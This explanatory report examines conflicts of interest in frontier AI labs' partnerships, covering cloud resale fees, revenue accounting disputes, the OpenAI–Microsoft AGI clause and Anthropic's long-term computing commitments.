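# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' commercial partnerships and the governance of revenue-driven decisions at frontier labs

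## What a conflict of interest is and how frontier labs are owned

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of theirs from larger technology companies, some of which also own shares in them, sell their products and compete with them. Both labs have told the public that they exist to benefit humanity. A choice that makes money often serves that mission too. A conflict of interest arises when it might not, and the person or company making the choice has a financial stake in it.

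### Primary duty and secondary interest

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors who prescribe their products. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict of interest as circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's health. Secondary interests include money, promotion and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

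A judge who owns shares in a company that appears in her court has a conflict of interest even if she rules correctly, because the shares might influence her ruling. Saying so describes her situation without accusing her of anything.

People with a conflict of interest tend to reply that they would never let money sway them. The National Academies committee answers that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motive, that the motives behind institutional decisions are even less clear, and that money can influence people without their noticing. Another common reply is that people should be judged on their decisions, not their finances. But those affected by a decision often cannot assess it, and the experts who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close, with decent reasons for several options, so a sound argument for the chosen option does not show why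 it was chosen.

### Three kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict of interest comes from a person's private stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept about 237 million shares after the company's initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange) in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so any decision he makes that moves the share price also changes his wealth. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that he and his six co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces his private financial interest but does not remove it.

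A company can itself have a conflict of interest, between its revenue and its stated mission. If a lab's safety team asks for another month of tests on a model that is ready for sale, every week of delay costs the lab money. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise shows that he recognises the pressure, but whether the company withstands it can only be judged from its later decisions.

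Partners also bring conflicts of interest when they hold several roles with competing incentives. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sells computing power to Anthropic and also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Writing in *ProMarket*, Shishene Jing, a former US Federal Trade Commission staff member, warns that SpaceX could exploit what it learns about Anthropic's training schedule or let its service worsen at a critical moment. Jing also sees the opposite danger, that SpaceX could earn so much from Anthropic that xAI stops competing hard. Jing reports no instance of either.

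### Five roles a partner can hold

An investor owns shares in a lab, or has lent it money that can turn into shares. A supplier sells it chips or computing power. A reseller, also called a channel partner, sells the lab's models to its own customers and keeps part of the price. A customer uses the models in its own business. A rival sells competing models.

| Partner | Investor in | Supplier to | Reseller for | Customer of | Rival with |
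|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | its own AI models |
| Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Copilot |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | AI developers generally (chips) | – | – | – |

Most of the entries about Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. Reuters gives the customer role for the cloud companies only as a group. Jing covers Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and xAI and Amazon's dealings with OpenAI. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that bought Anthropic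 shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. A dash means that none of these accounts establishes the role, though Nvidia may still have it.

Google, for example, gains as an investor when Anthropic grows. As a supplier, it gains when Anthropic buys more computing, whether or not Anthropic profits from it. As a reseller, it wants customers to buy Claude through Google's cloud service rather than directly from Anthropic. As a customer, it wants a low price, and as a rival, it would prefer that cloud customers choose Gemini. Some of these interests conflict when computing capacity runs short and Google has to decide who gets it.

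Anthropic warned prospective investors, in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and damage its access to computing. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is good evidence that Anthropic thought the danger worth disclosing, but not that any partner has acted on such a conflict.

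Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes technology companies' stakes in their AI competitors as hedges, since a company whose own AI falls behind can soften the loss with its shares in the winner. He also speculates that the investors have stopped short of control only because control would raise red flags.

Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to the end of September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. In early December, Microsoft's shares fell about 3% after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*. The news probably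 explains only part of the fall, since the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost about 2% the same day. Even so, Microsoft has reason to care how fast OpenAI's sales grow.

### Why the labs need outside money

A lab has to reserve chips, buildings and electricity well before it knows how good its next model will be or how many people will pay for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's summary of the amended prospectus of 2 November. That loss is small for a company growing so fast, so day-to-day trading is not the main source of Anthropic's financial strain.

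At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Its cash and investments cover the roughly $69.8 billion due within a year almost twice over. Unless it renegotiates, Anthropic can pay the remaining $826 billion or so only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep putting money in. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, and the private sale to technology companies raised another $26 billion.

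Slower sales are more than a disappointment for a lab in this position, because it has already spent money it expected growth to bring in. Lévesque (2026) goes further in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of corporate structure at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She argues that the need for capital draws all three companies towards the market whatever their legal form, and that they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". The balance sheet supports her first claim but cannot establish the second, which is about how the companies decided particular cases.

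### What a public benefit corporation is

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted the legal form of a public benefit corporation, which is meant to leave room for goals besides profit. A public benefit corporation is still a for-profit company. It has shareholders and can pay them dividends, and its legal form does not limit what they earn. Its directors, however, have a different duty from those of an ordinary corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, Anthropic explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term.

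The instruction to "balance" does not rank the three, which complicates treating revenue as a secondary interest. The National Academies committee distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which someone owes two duties and either could reasonably take priority. A director of a public benefit corporation who accepts a little more risk for a lot more revenue might be doing exactly what the law requires.

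The labs, however, have promised more than the law requires. OpenAI's charter, which Lévesque quotes, states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Revenue is secondary by that standard. A decision can therefore be lawful balancing under the statute and still break the company's public commitments. Critics and defenders of a lab often fail to address each other's arguments because they are applying different standards.

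### Who owns each lab

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, is still controlled by one, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the Foundation's shares and share rights at the end of 2025. Because of this stake, the Foundation gains financially when the company it can overrule does well.

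Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that, under the terms Anthropic filed just before the share sale, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, both in non-voting shares. The founders hold just over half of the general shareholder vote, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the directors.

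Google's parent company, Alphabet, wholly owns Google DeepMind. Lévesque classifies Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, although DeepMind, too, says its mission is to benefit humanity.

Meta is also an ordinary listed company that develops its models in-house and earns most of its money from advertising. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares with extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his arrangement as one of the precedents for Anthropic's.

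SpaceX bought xAI in a deal announced in February 2026, and went public in June. NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026) puts Musk's holding at roughly 42% of SpaceX's equity and 82% of its votes.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can draw on a parent company's other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so conflicts of interest involving partners affect them most, although all five labs are under pressure to earn revenue.

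### From an arrangement to a decision

Showing that ownership changed a decision takes more than a list of shareholders. It requires separate evidence on whether an arrangement creates an incentive, whether that incentive bears on a decision, and whether any rule or body might check it. Nvidia is a good example because Jing describes in detail the worry that a dominant chipmaker that owns parts of some labs might serve those labs first when chips are scarce.

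The arrangement is the easiest part of a conflict of interest to establish, using contracts, securities filings and audited accounts. A company is legally liable for false statements in a public filing, so a filing deserves more weight than a leaked draft, and a leaked draft more than a report from unnamed sources. Nobody disputes, for example, that Nvidia both sells chips to AI developers and invests in some of them.

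To show an incentive, one has to identify who decides, what they gain or lose under each option, and whether the amount is big enough to matter to them. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, was worth about 5% of Amazon's own market value at the time of the IPO, by Asianet Newsable's calculation, which is a lot of money but a small part of Amazon. Nvidia's incentives are mixed. It gains if the labs it part-owns do well, but it also profits from selling chips to other customers, who have a reason to look for another chipmaker if Nvidia slights them. Jing argues that the duty to maximise shareholders' interests would make favouritism "not just incentivized but required". This seems too strong, because directors have wide latitude over how they pursue profit, and the antitrust liability that Jing herself discusses gives them a reason to avoid it.

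Showing that an incentive changed a decision is much harder, because it requires showing what would have happened without the incentive. The best evidence is emails or board minutes from the time, or sworn testimony, in which the decision-makers give their reasons. Without such records, one can compare the decision with what the company did before it had the financial tie, or with what similar companies without the tie did in the same position. Either way, one must also rule out other explanations, such as technical limits, legal advice or a real change of mind about safety. If a decision came soon after a deal, that is a reason to investigate, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the deal influenced the decision.

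Persuasive evidence that Nvidia's stakes in AI labs affected its decisions would be delivery records showing that those labs received chips sooner or more cheaply than other buyers, after accounting for order size and date. Jing writes that no public evidence suggests this has happened. Because such records are private, the lack of public evidence does little to rule out favoritism, and it is not a sign of favoritism either. Even if Nvidia did favor these labs, that would be misconduct only if it broke a law, a contract or a duty Nvidia owed to someone.

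A check works only if the body that holds the power learns of the matter in time, is free of the same interest, and can enforce its decision. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. He was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a formal power can fail under pressure, but not evidence that money overrode a judgement about safety.

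## Selling through cloud companies that also invest, supply and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power over the internet, and each runs a marketplace where its cloud customers can buy other companies' software. Anthropic sells Claude through all three. For years, OpenAI's main cloud partner was Microsoft, and their contract made some payments and rights depend on how advanced OpenAI's technology became.

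### One sale, step by step

Suppose an insurance company keeps its records on Amazon's cloud and wants Claude to help sort claims. It buys Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, and pays by usage. Anthropic sets the price and contracts with the insurer directly, as Reuters reports from the draft prospectus. Amazon adds the charge to the insurer's cloud bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft do the same for their own customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

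The insurer gets Claude through an existing account, and Anthropic gains a customer that its own sales staff might never have reached. Anthropic therefore presents the arrangement to investors as an advantage.

Because Amazon bills the customer, it also learns who is buying Claude, how much they use and on what terms. The billing data doesn't include what the insurer typed into Claude. Whether Amazon or Anthropic can read that depends on where the model runs and on the service's data terms.

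In 2025, Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, or 47% of its revenue. Reuters calculates that it paid back about $351 million of this in fees, or roughly 16%. Sales through the two companies made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports total revenue of $41 million and $386 million in those years, so sales through the two companies grew from about $5 million in 2023 to more than $2 billion in 2025.

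In the first half of 2026 the share was 48%, or about $7.8 billion, but that figure includes a third cloud company, Microsoft. Since the share barely rose even with Microsoft included, Anthropic's direct sales must have grown about as fast as its cloud sales. Anthropic still depends heavily on its cloud partners, but these figures show no sign that the dependence is growing as quickly as it did before 2026.

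The fee rate, however, may have risen sharply. Anthropic's payments to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. All its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025 came to $120 million, so the fees in the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. That is around 35% of the $7.8 billion in cloud sales, more than double the 2025 rate. The three cloud companies' actual rate could be lower, because the total includes fees to Anthropic's other channel partners.

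The cloud partners also collect money that customers owe Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed $909 million, and the partners were responsible for collecting 60% of it (about $545 million), up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow. It does depend on the partners for this money, but the amount is small compared with its cash reserves.

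### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI have recorded sales through partners differently, which makes their revenues hard to compare. Under accounting rules, a company that sells its own product to the customer is the principal. It records the whole price as revenue and any commission as a cost. A company that only arranges a sale for someone else is an agent and records just its commission as revenue. If a hotel is the principal when it sells a $100 room through a booking website, it records $100 of revenue, even though the website keeps part of the money.

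Anthropic uses this gross method for marketplace sales. Under the net method, it would subtract the partner's fee before recording revenue. The table applies both methods to a hypothetical $100 sale with a $16 fee and another $50 in computing and other costs.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's fee, recorded as a cost | $16 | – |
| Other costs (assumed) | $50 | $50 |
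| Profit | $34 | $34 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 34% | about 40% |

Cash and profit are the same under both methods, but the gross method reports more revenue, which makes the business look larger and its profit margin lower.

In 2025, Anthropic's gross revenue was $4.585 billion. Subtracting the $351 million in fees leaves net revenue of about $4.234 billion, 7.7% lower, and reduces the share coming through Amazon and Google from 47% to about 43%. It doesn't change the operating loss, which Reuters puts at more than $8 billion.

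The method matters more in 2026 because the fees are larger. Subtracting all the channel fees would cut first-half revenue by roughly 17%, from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion.

Gross accounting can also give a company whose investors watch revenue growth closely some reason to prefer a less profitable sale. Suppose Anthropic can sell the same service directly for $90, or through a marketplace for $100 with a $35 fee. The direct sale leaves it $25 better off, but the marketplace sale adds $10 more to reported revenue. Investors can see the fees among its costs, which weakens the incentive, and nobody has shown that Anthropic chose a sales channel for this reason.

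### OpenAI's complaint

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that Anthropic's figures were "artificially inflated". Anthropic was then reporting a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $30 billion. Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic* reports that Dresser put the exaggeration at roughly $8 billion. Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* points out that subtracting this amount would have put Anthropic at $22 billion, behind the $24 billion to $25 billion that OpenAI claimed.

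Anthropic replied that it is the principal in these sales and that the cloud platforms are only distribution channels. Both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Mills cites Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, who says the choice of method depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

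On that test, both labs could be right, because their contracts differed. Anthropic sets Claude's price, delivers the service and contracts with the customer. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and sold them through Azure, its cloud service. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when a customer spent $1 through a cloud partner, OpenAI recorded only its 20-cent cut as revenue. Recording the full dollar would have multiplied OpenAI's revenue from that sale by five, whereas Anthropic's choice in 2025 was between recording $1 and recording 84 cents.

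Dresser's $8 billion estimate looks too high. It is 27% of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, but the fees Anthropic later disclosed were about 17% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the adjustment would be around $5 billion, which would have left the two labs roughly level. Dresser had to estimate the fees in a rival's private contracts before Anthropic published its accounts, and her employer stood to gain from a large estimate. Albergotti also reported a gap of up to $8 billion, but that was the amount OpenAI would add to its own figure by using the gross method.

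OpenAI had objected to the gross method of reporting revenue, but it later used that method for investors. News outlets reported in September that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills reported on 8 October that the figure was really $50 billion, and that OpenAI had "grossed up" the number because investors wanted one they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI therefore had a fair point about comparability.

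Technology shares fell that day, partly because investors who tried to put the two labs' figures on the same basis got a lower number for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Dong (董) in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Investors also concluded that they lacked the information to convert the figures accurately. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable if a company applies it consistently.

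Run rates can mislead by more than the choice of accounting method does. Anthropic was advertising a run rate above $9 billion when its actual revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion. Sales were growing very fast, so the higher number, though not false, described the end of the year rather than the whole year.

### What the partners can see and decide

Anthropic warns in its public prospectus that the cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models. In the earlier draft, Anthropic also says that knowing its pricing and terms could affect how much computing power the providers allocate to it and how hard they try to sell Claude.

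Suppose Google can see from its marketplace records that a bank buys a lot of Claude at a particular discount. Google also sells Gemini, so it could offer the bank a slightly lower price at the right moment. Google could prevent this by keeping marketplace records from the staff who sell Gemini, but Anthropic cannot easily check whether this separation works.

Supplying computing power gives the partners more leverage. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips rented from the companies that resell the model, and says that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming". A lab in that position may hesitate to argue with a reseller over fees. This leverage comes from the contracts, and Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares add little to it.

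The partners also have reasons to treat Anthropic well. If Amazon sells $100 of its own model, it keeps all the revenue after costs. If it sells $100 of Claude, it keeps a fee, but it also earns money from the computing power Anthropic rents and owns part of a company that the sale makes slightly more valuable. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). That is nearly 50 times what Amazon and Google together collected in marketplace fees in all of 2025.

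Those gains are mostly unrealized, and they depend far more on Anthropic's valuation than on any one sale. An Amazon manager whose job is to promote Amazon's own models may care little about them. Amazon as a whole, though, would damage a very large investment by holding Claude back.

Competition between the clouds protects Anthropic too. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* notes that Claude was the first leading model family available on all three big cloud platforms. If one platform made Claude hard to find or slow to run, some customers could buy it from another, or from Anthropic itself. Switching would be harder for a customer with all its data on one cloud.

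Cloud sales of Claude have grown rapidly since 2023, so the partners do not appear to be trying to suppress it. Favouritism is still possible, because Claude might have sold even better with their full support. Anthropic says that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny, including a study by the US Federal Trade Commission.

### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, also invested $1 billion in the lab in 2019. It then acquired a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which lets it use the lab's models and some of its research in Microsoft products. It later became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies ended that general exclusivity in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), but Microsoft kept exclusive rights over OpenAI's application programming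 interface (API), which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement alongside OpenAI's reorganisation. Several of its terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, and the amended terms are the latest published.

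| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until experts verified AGI, or 2030 if sooner | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except where Microsoft needs them to sell products |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API through Azure only until AGI, with a few exceptions; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
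| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until experts verified AGI | Until 2030, at the same percentage, with a cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI models | None |

The October terms come mainly from Microsoft (2025) and the April terms from OpenAI (2026). Neither announcement gives the percentage that OpenAI pays. A person familiar with the matter told The Irish Times that it is 20% of OpenAI's revenue from product sales, including sales on rival clouds. The size of the cap is also undisclosed. OpenAI calls it a "total cap", but one of the newspaper's sources thought it was probably annual. A total cap would let OpenAI finish paying early if it grew fast enough, whereas an annual cap would limit each year's payment.

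Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That total combines the revenue share with other commercial arrangements, so it does not show the size of the revenue share alone.

### How Amazon's investment changed the terms

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon that included up to $50 billion of investment. Amazon wanted to offer OpenAI's products on its cloud, but Microsoft still had exclusive rights over part of that business.

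The companies first tried to reconcile the Amazon deal with those rights by distinguishing stateless APIs from stateful systems. A stateless API answers each request without any record of earlier ones. A stateful system remembers what has happened so far, which helps an AI agent carry out long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI and Amazon planned to build a stateful system for agents. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2026) said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's stateless APIs. In its copy of the joint statement, OpenAI specified that any stateless calls arising from the Amazon partnership would also run on Azure.

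Amazon could host products that counted as stateful, while the business for stateless products belonged to Microsoft. Engineers can often build the same service either way, or mix the two, so a software design choice also determined which company got paid.

The compromise lasted two months. The *Financial Times* had reported that Microsoft considered legal action for breach of contract, according to The Irish Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's plans with Amazon were the immediate reason for the renegotiation. In her April memo, Dresser said that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are" and called demand for the Amazon service "staggering". She had a reason to promote the new channel to her staff, but her account fits the reported dispute. Later that month, OpenAI won the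 right to sell on every cloud.

In this case, a partnership does seem to have affected a decision. Microsoft's contract restricted where OpenAI could sell. A new investor wanted to sell where the contract restricted sales, and the parties changed it. This suggests hard bargaining between companies with competing interests, not impropriety by either.

The new terms also changed what each company earns from selling access to OpenAI's models. Before April, if Microsoft sold $100 of access on Azure, it reportedly passed $20 to OpenAI. It now passes on nothing. If OpenAI sells $100 of access directly, it owes Microsoft $20 until its payments reach the cap. Both companies therefore have a stronger reason than before to compete for customers, OpenAI by selling to them directly and Microsoft by keeping them on Azure.

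When OpenAI sells through Amazon, three companies share the revenue. Suppose Amazon charges OpenAI the same 16% that Anthropic paid on average in 2025, and Microsoft's share applies to the rest. From a $100 sale, Amazon would keep $16, Microsoft would get $16.80 and OpenAI would keep $67.20. Microsoft makes money when its biggest cloud rival sells OpenAI's products, and its stake in OpenAI gives it a further interest in those sales.

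Microsoft also sells Claude, but its incentives are different. It collects only a fee on Claude sales, while it owes no revenue share when it sells OpenAI's models under its licence. However, it must pay to run OpenAI's models, so which sale earns it more depends on figures the companies do not publish.

### Putting a price on a technical judgement

Before April 2026, deciding whether OpenAI had built AGI would have been a commercial decision as well as a scientific one. Under the October 2025 terms, verifying that it had would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's research methods.

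Dong cites Bloomberg reporting that OpenAI expected about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026. If Microsoft's 20% share applied to all of it, OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $7 billion for the year. Verifying AGI one year earlier could therefore have saved OpenAI up to that amount at 2026 revenue levels, and more as revenue grew. The saving might have been smaller, since some revenue may fall outside the agreement.

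Microsoft had the opposite incentive because it would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI arrived. Neither company could therefore offer a disinterested opinion on whether AGI had arrived.

The definition was open to interpretation. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages people earn. A system might outperform people at writing software but fail at nursing, or do well in tests but need constant supervision in an office. Reasonable experts could disagree about how to apply the definition even with no money at stake, so it would be hard to tell whether money had influenced one side's view.

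The October agreement was meant to address the conflict by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could have stopped OpenAI from claiming AGI too early to escape its payments. But it would have acted only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it offered less protection if OpenAI had some other reason to delay one. Microsoft also did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how they would interpret the definition. Even if the panel were independent of both companies, it could still depend on them for nearly everything it knew about a secret model.

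By the time of the April amendment, the AGI clause threatened only Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research and its income. The October agreement had already extended Microsoft's licence to 2032 and included models built after AGI. Some accounts of the amendment overstate the clause's remaining effect. The Irish Times, for example, describes it as cutting Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

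A clause of this kind is reasonable in principle, because a lab that promises to develop AGI for everyone's benefit may not want to give one investor commercial rights over it. Tying those rights to a technical milestone protects the mission if the lab judges the milestone honestly, but it also gives the lab a financial incentive to judge it a particular way.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI milestone in their agreement with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 whatever OpenAI builds. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," and added that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI "triggering the AGI clause". This is good evidence that people close to Microsoft took the risk seriously, but not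 that OpenAI ever planned to make a false declaration. None of the published accounts describes an attempt to do so.

Fixed dates remove the reward for declaring AGI early, but at least one technical judgement under the agreement still has financial consequences. OpenAI must launch its products on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". If the companies disagree about whether Azure can run a new product, the outcome will determine whether OpenAI can launch it first on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

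## Long-term computing contracts with investors

The fees labs pay on marketplace sales are small compared with what they have promised to pay for computing power. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Several of the companies that will receive this money have also invested in Anthropic, and some release part of their funding only as Anthropic takes on more of their equipment.

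### Take-or-pay commitments

A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for a fixed amount of a service whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less. For example, if Anthropic needed only $80 billion of computing from Amazon, it would still owe the other $30 billion and get nothing for it. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

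Suppliers want these terms because they have to build the data centres first. Amazon has dedicated a data-centre campus, Rainier, to training and running Anthropic's models, and Amazon would have a lot of unused equipment if Anthropic backed out.

Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, listed minimum payments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, all due "regardless of usage", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The public prospectus of 26 October raised Google's minimum to $114.5 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion, Hindustan Times reports. The amended version of 2 November raised Google's again, to $121.3 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The three minimums now total about $276 billion.

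Anthropic signs these contracts based on forecasts. A bad forecast of demand in 2033 normally costs a company little in 2026, because the company can revise it. Once the company has relied on that forecast to commit to a minimum purchase, it owes the money even if the demand never appears.

Anthropic's customers have made few commitments of this kind. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, about 4% of what it has promised the three cloud companies. It now offers discounts to business customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums,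 which passes some of the risk to them. It tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

### Investment released in stages

In a milestone-based investment, the investor promises a total and pays it in instalments as agreed events occur. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each linked to a computing capacity milestone, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. In return, Amazon receives convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) or, now that Anthropic is listed, ordinary shares. The offer expires 30 months after the IPO, which would be May 2029. Those details come from Amazon's quarterly report, as summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

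The two accounts differ on who has to reach the milestones. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic must meet them, while capefearadvisors writes that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity. If capefearadvisors is right, Anthropic would receive Amazon's funding at about the same time as Amazon's bills. Neither account gives the amount of capacity required or the dates.

Reports of Amazon's total investment also differ, but probably only because of timing. NDTV Profit reports $13 billion invested and an option to invest $20 billion more, whereas Hindustan Times reports about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so Amazon may have invested another $5 billion between the two reports.

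Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in March to buy up to $20 billion of convertible notes and could swap up to $10 billion of them for non-voting shares at the IPO price. Less is known about Alphabet's milestones. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Google and the chipmaker AMD link part of their funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to the start-up of their equipment, but it gives no thresholds.

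Anthropic's deal with Broadcom shows most clearly how missing a revenue forecast can make a lab's borrowing more expensive. Broadcom helps make Google's specialised AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Under the March 2026 deal, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, annual interest would rise from $900 million to $1.3 billion, or Broadcom could convert the notes into shares worth about $11.8 billion.

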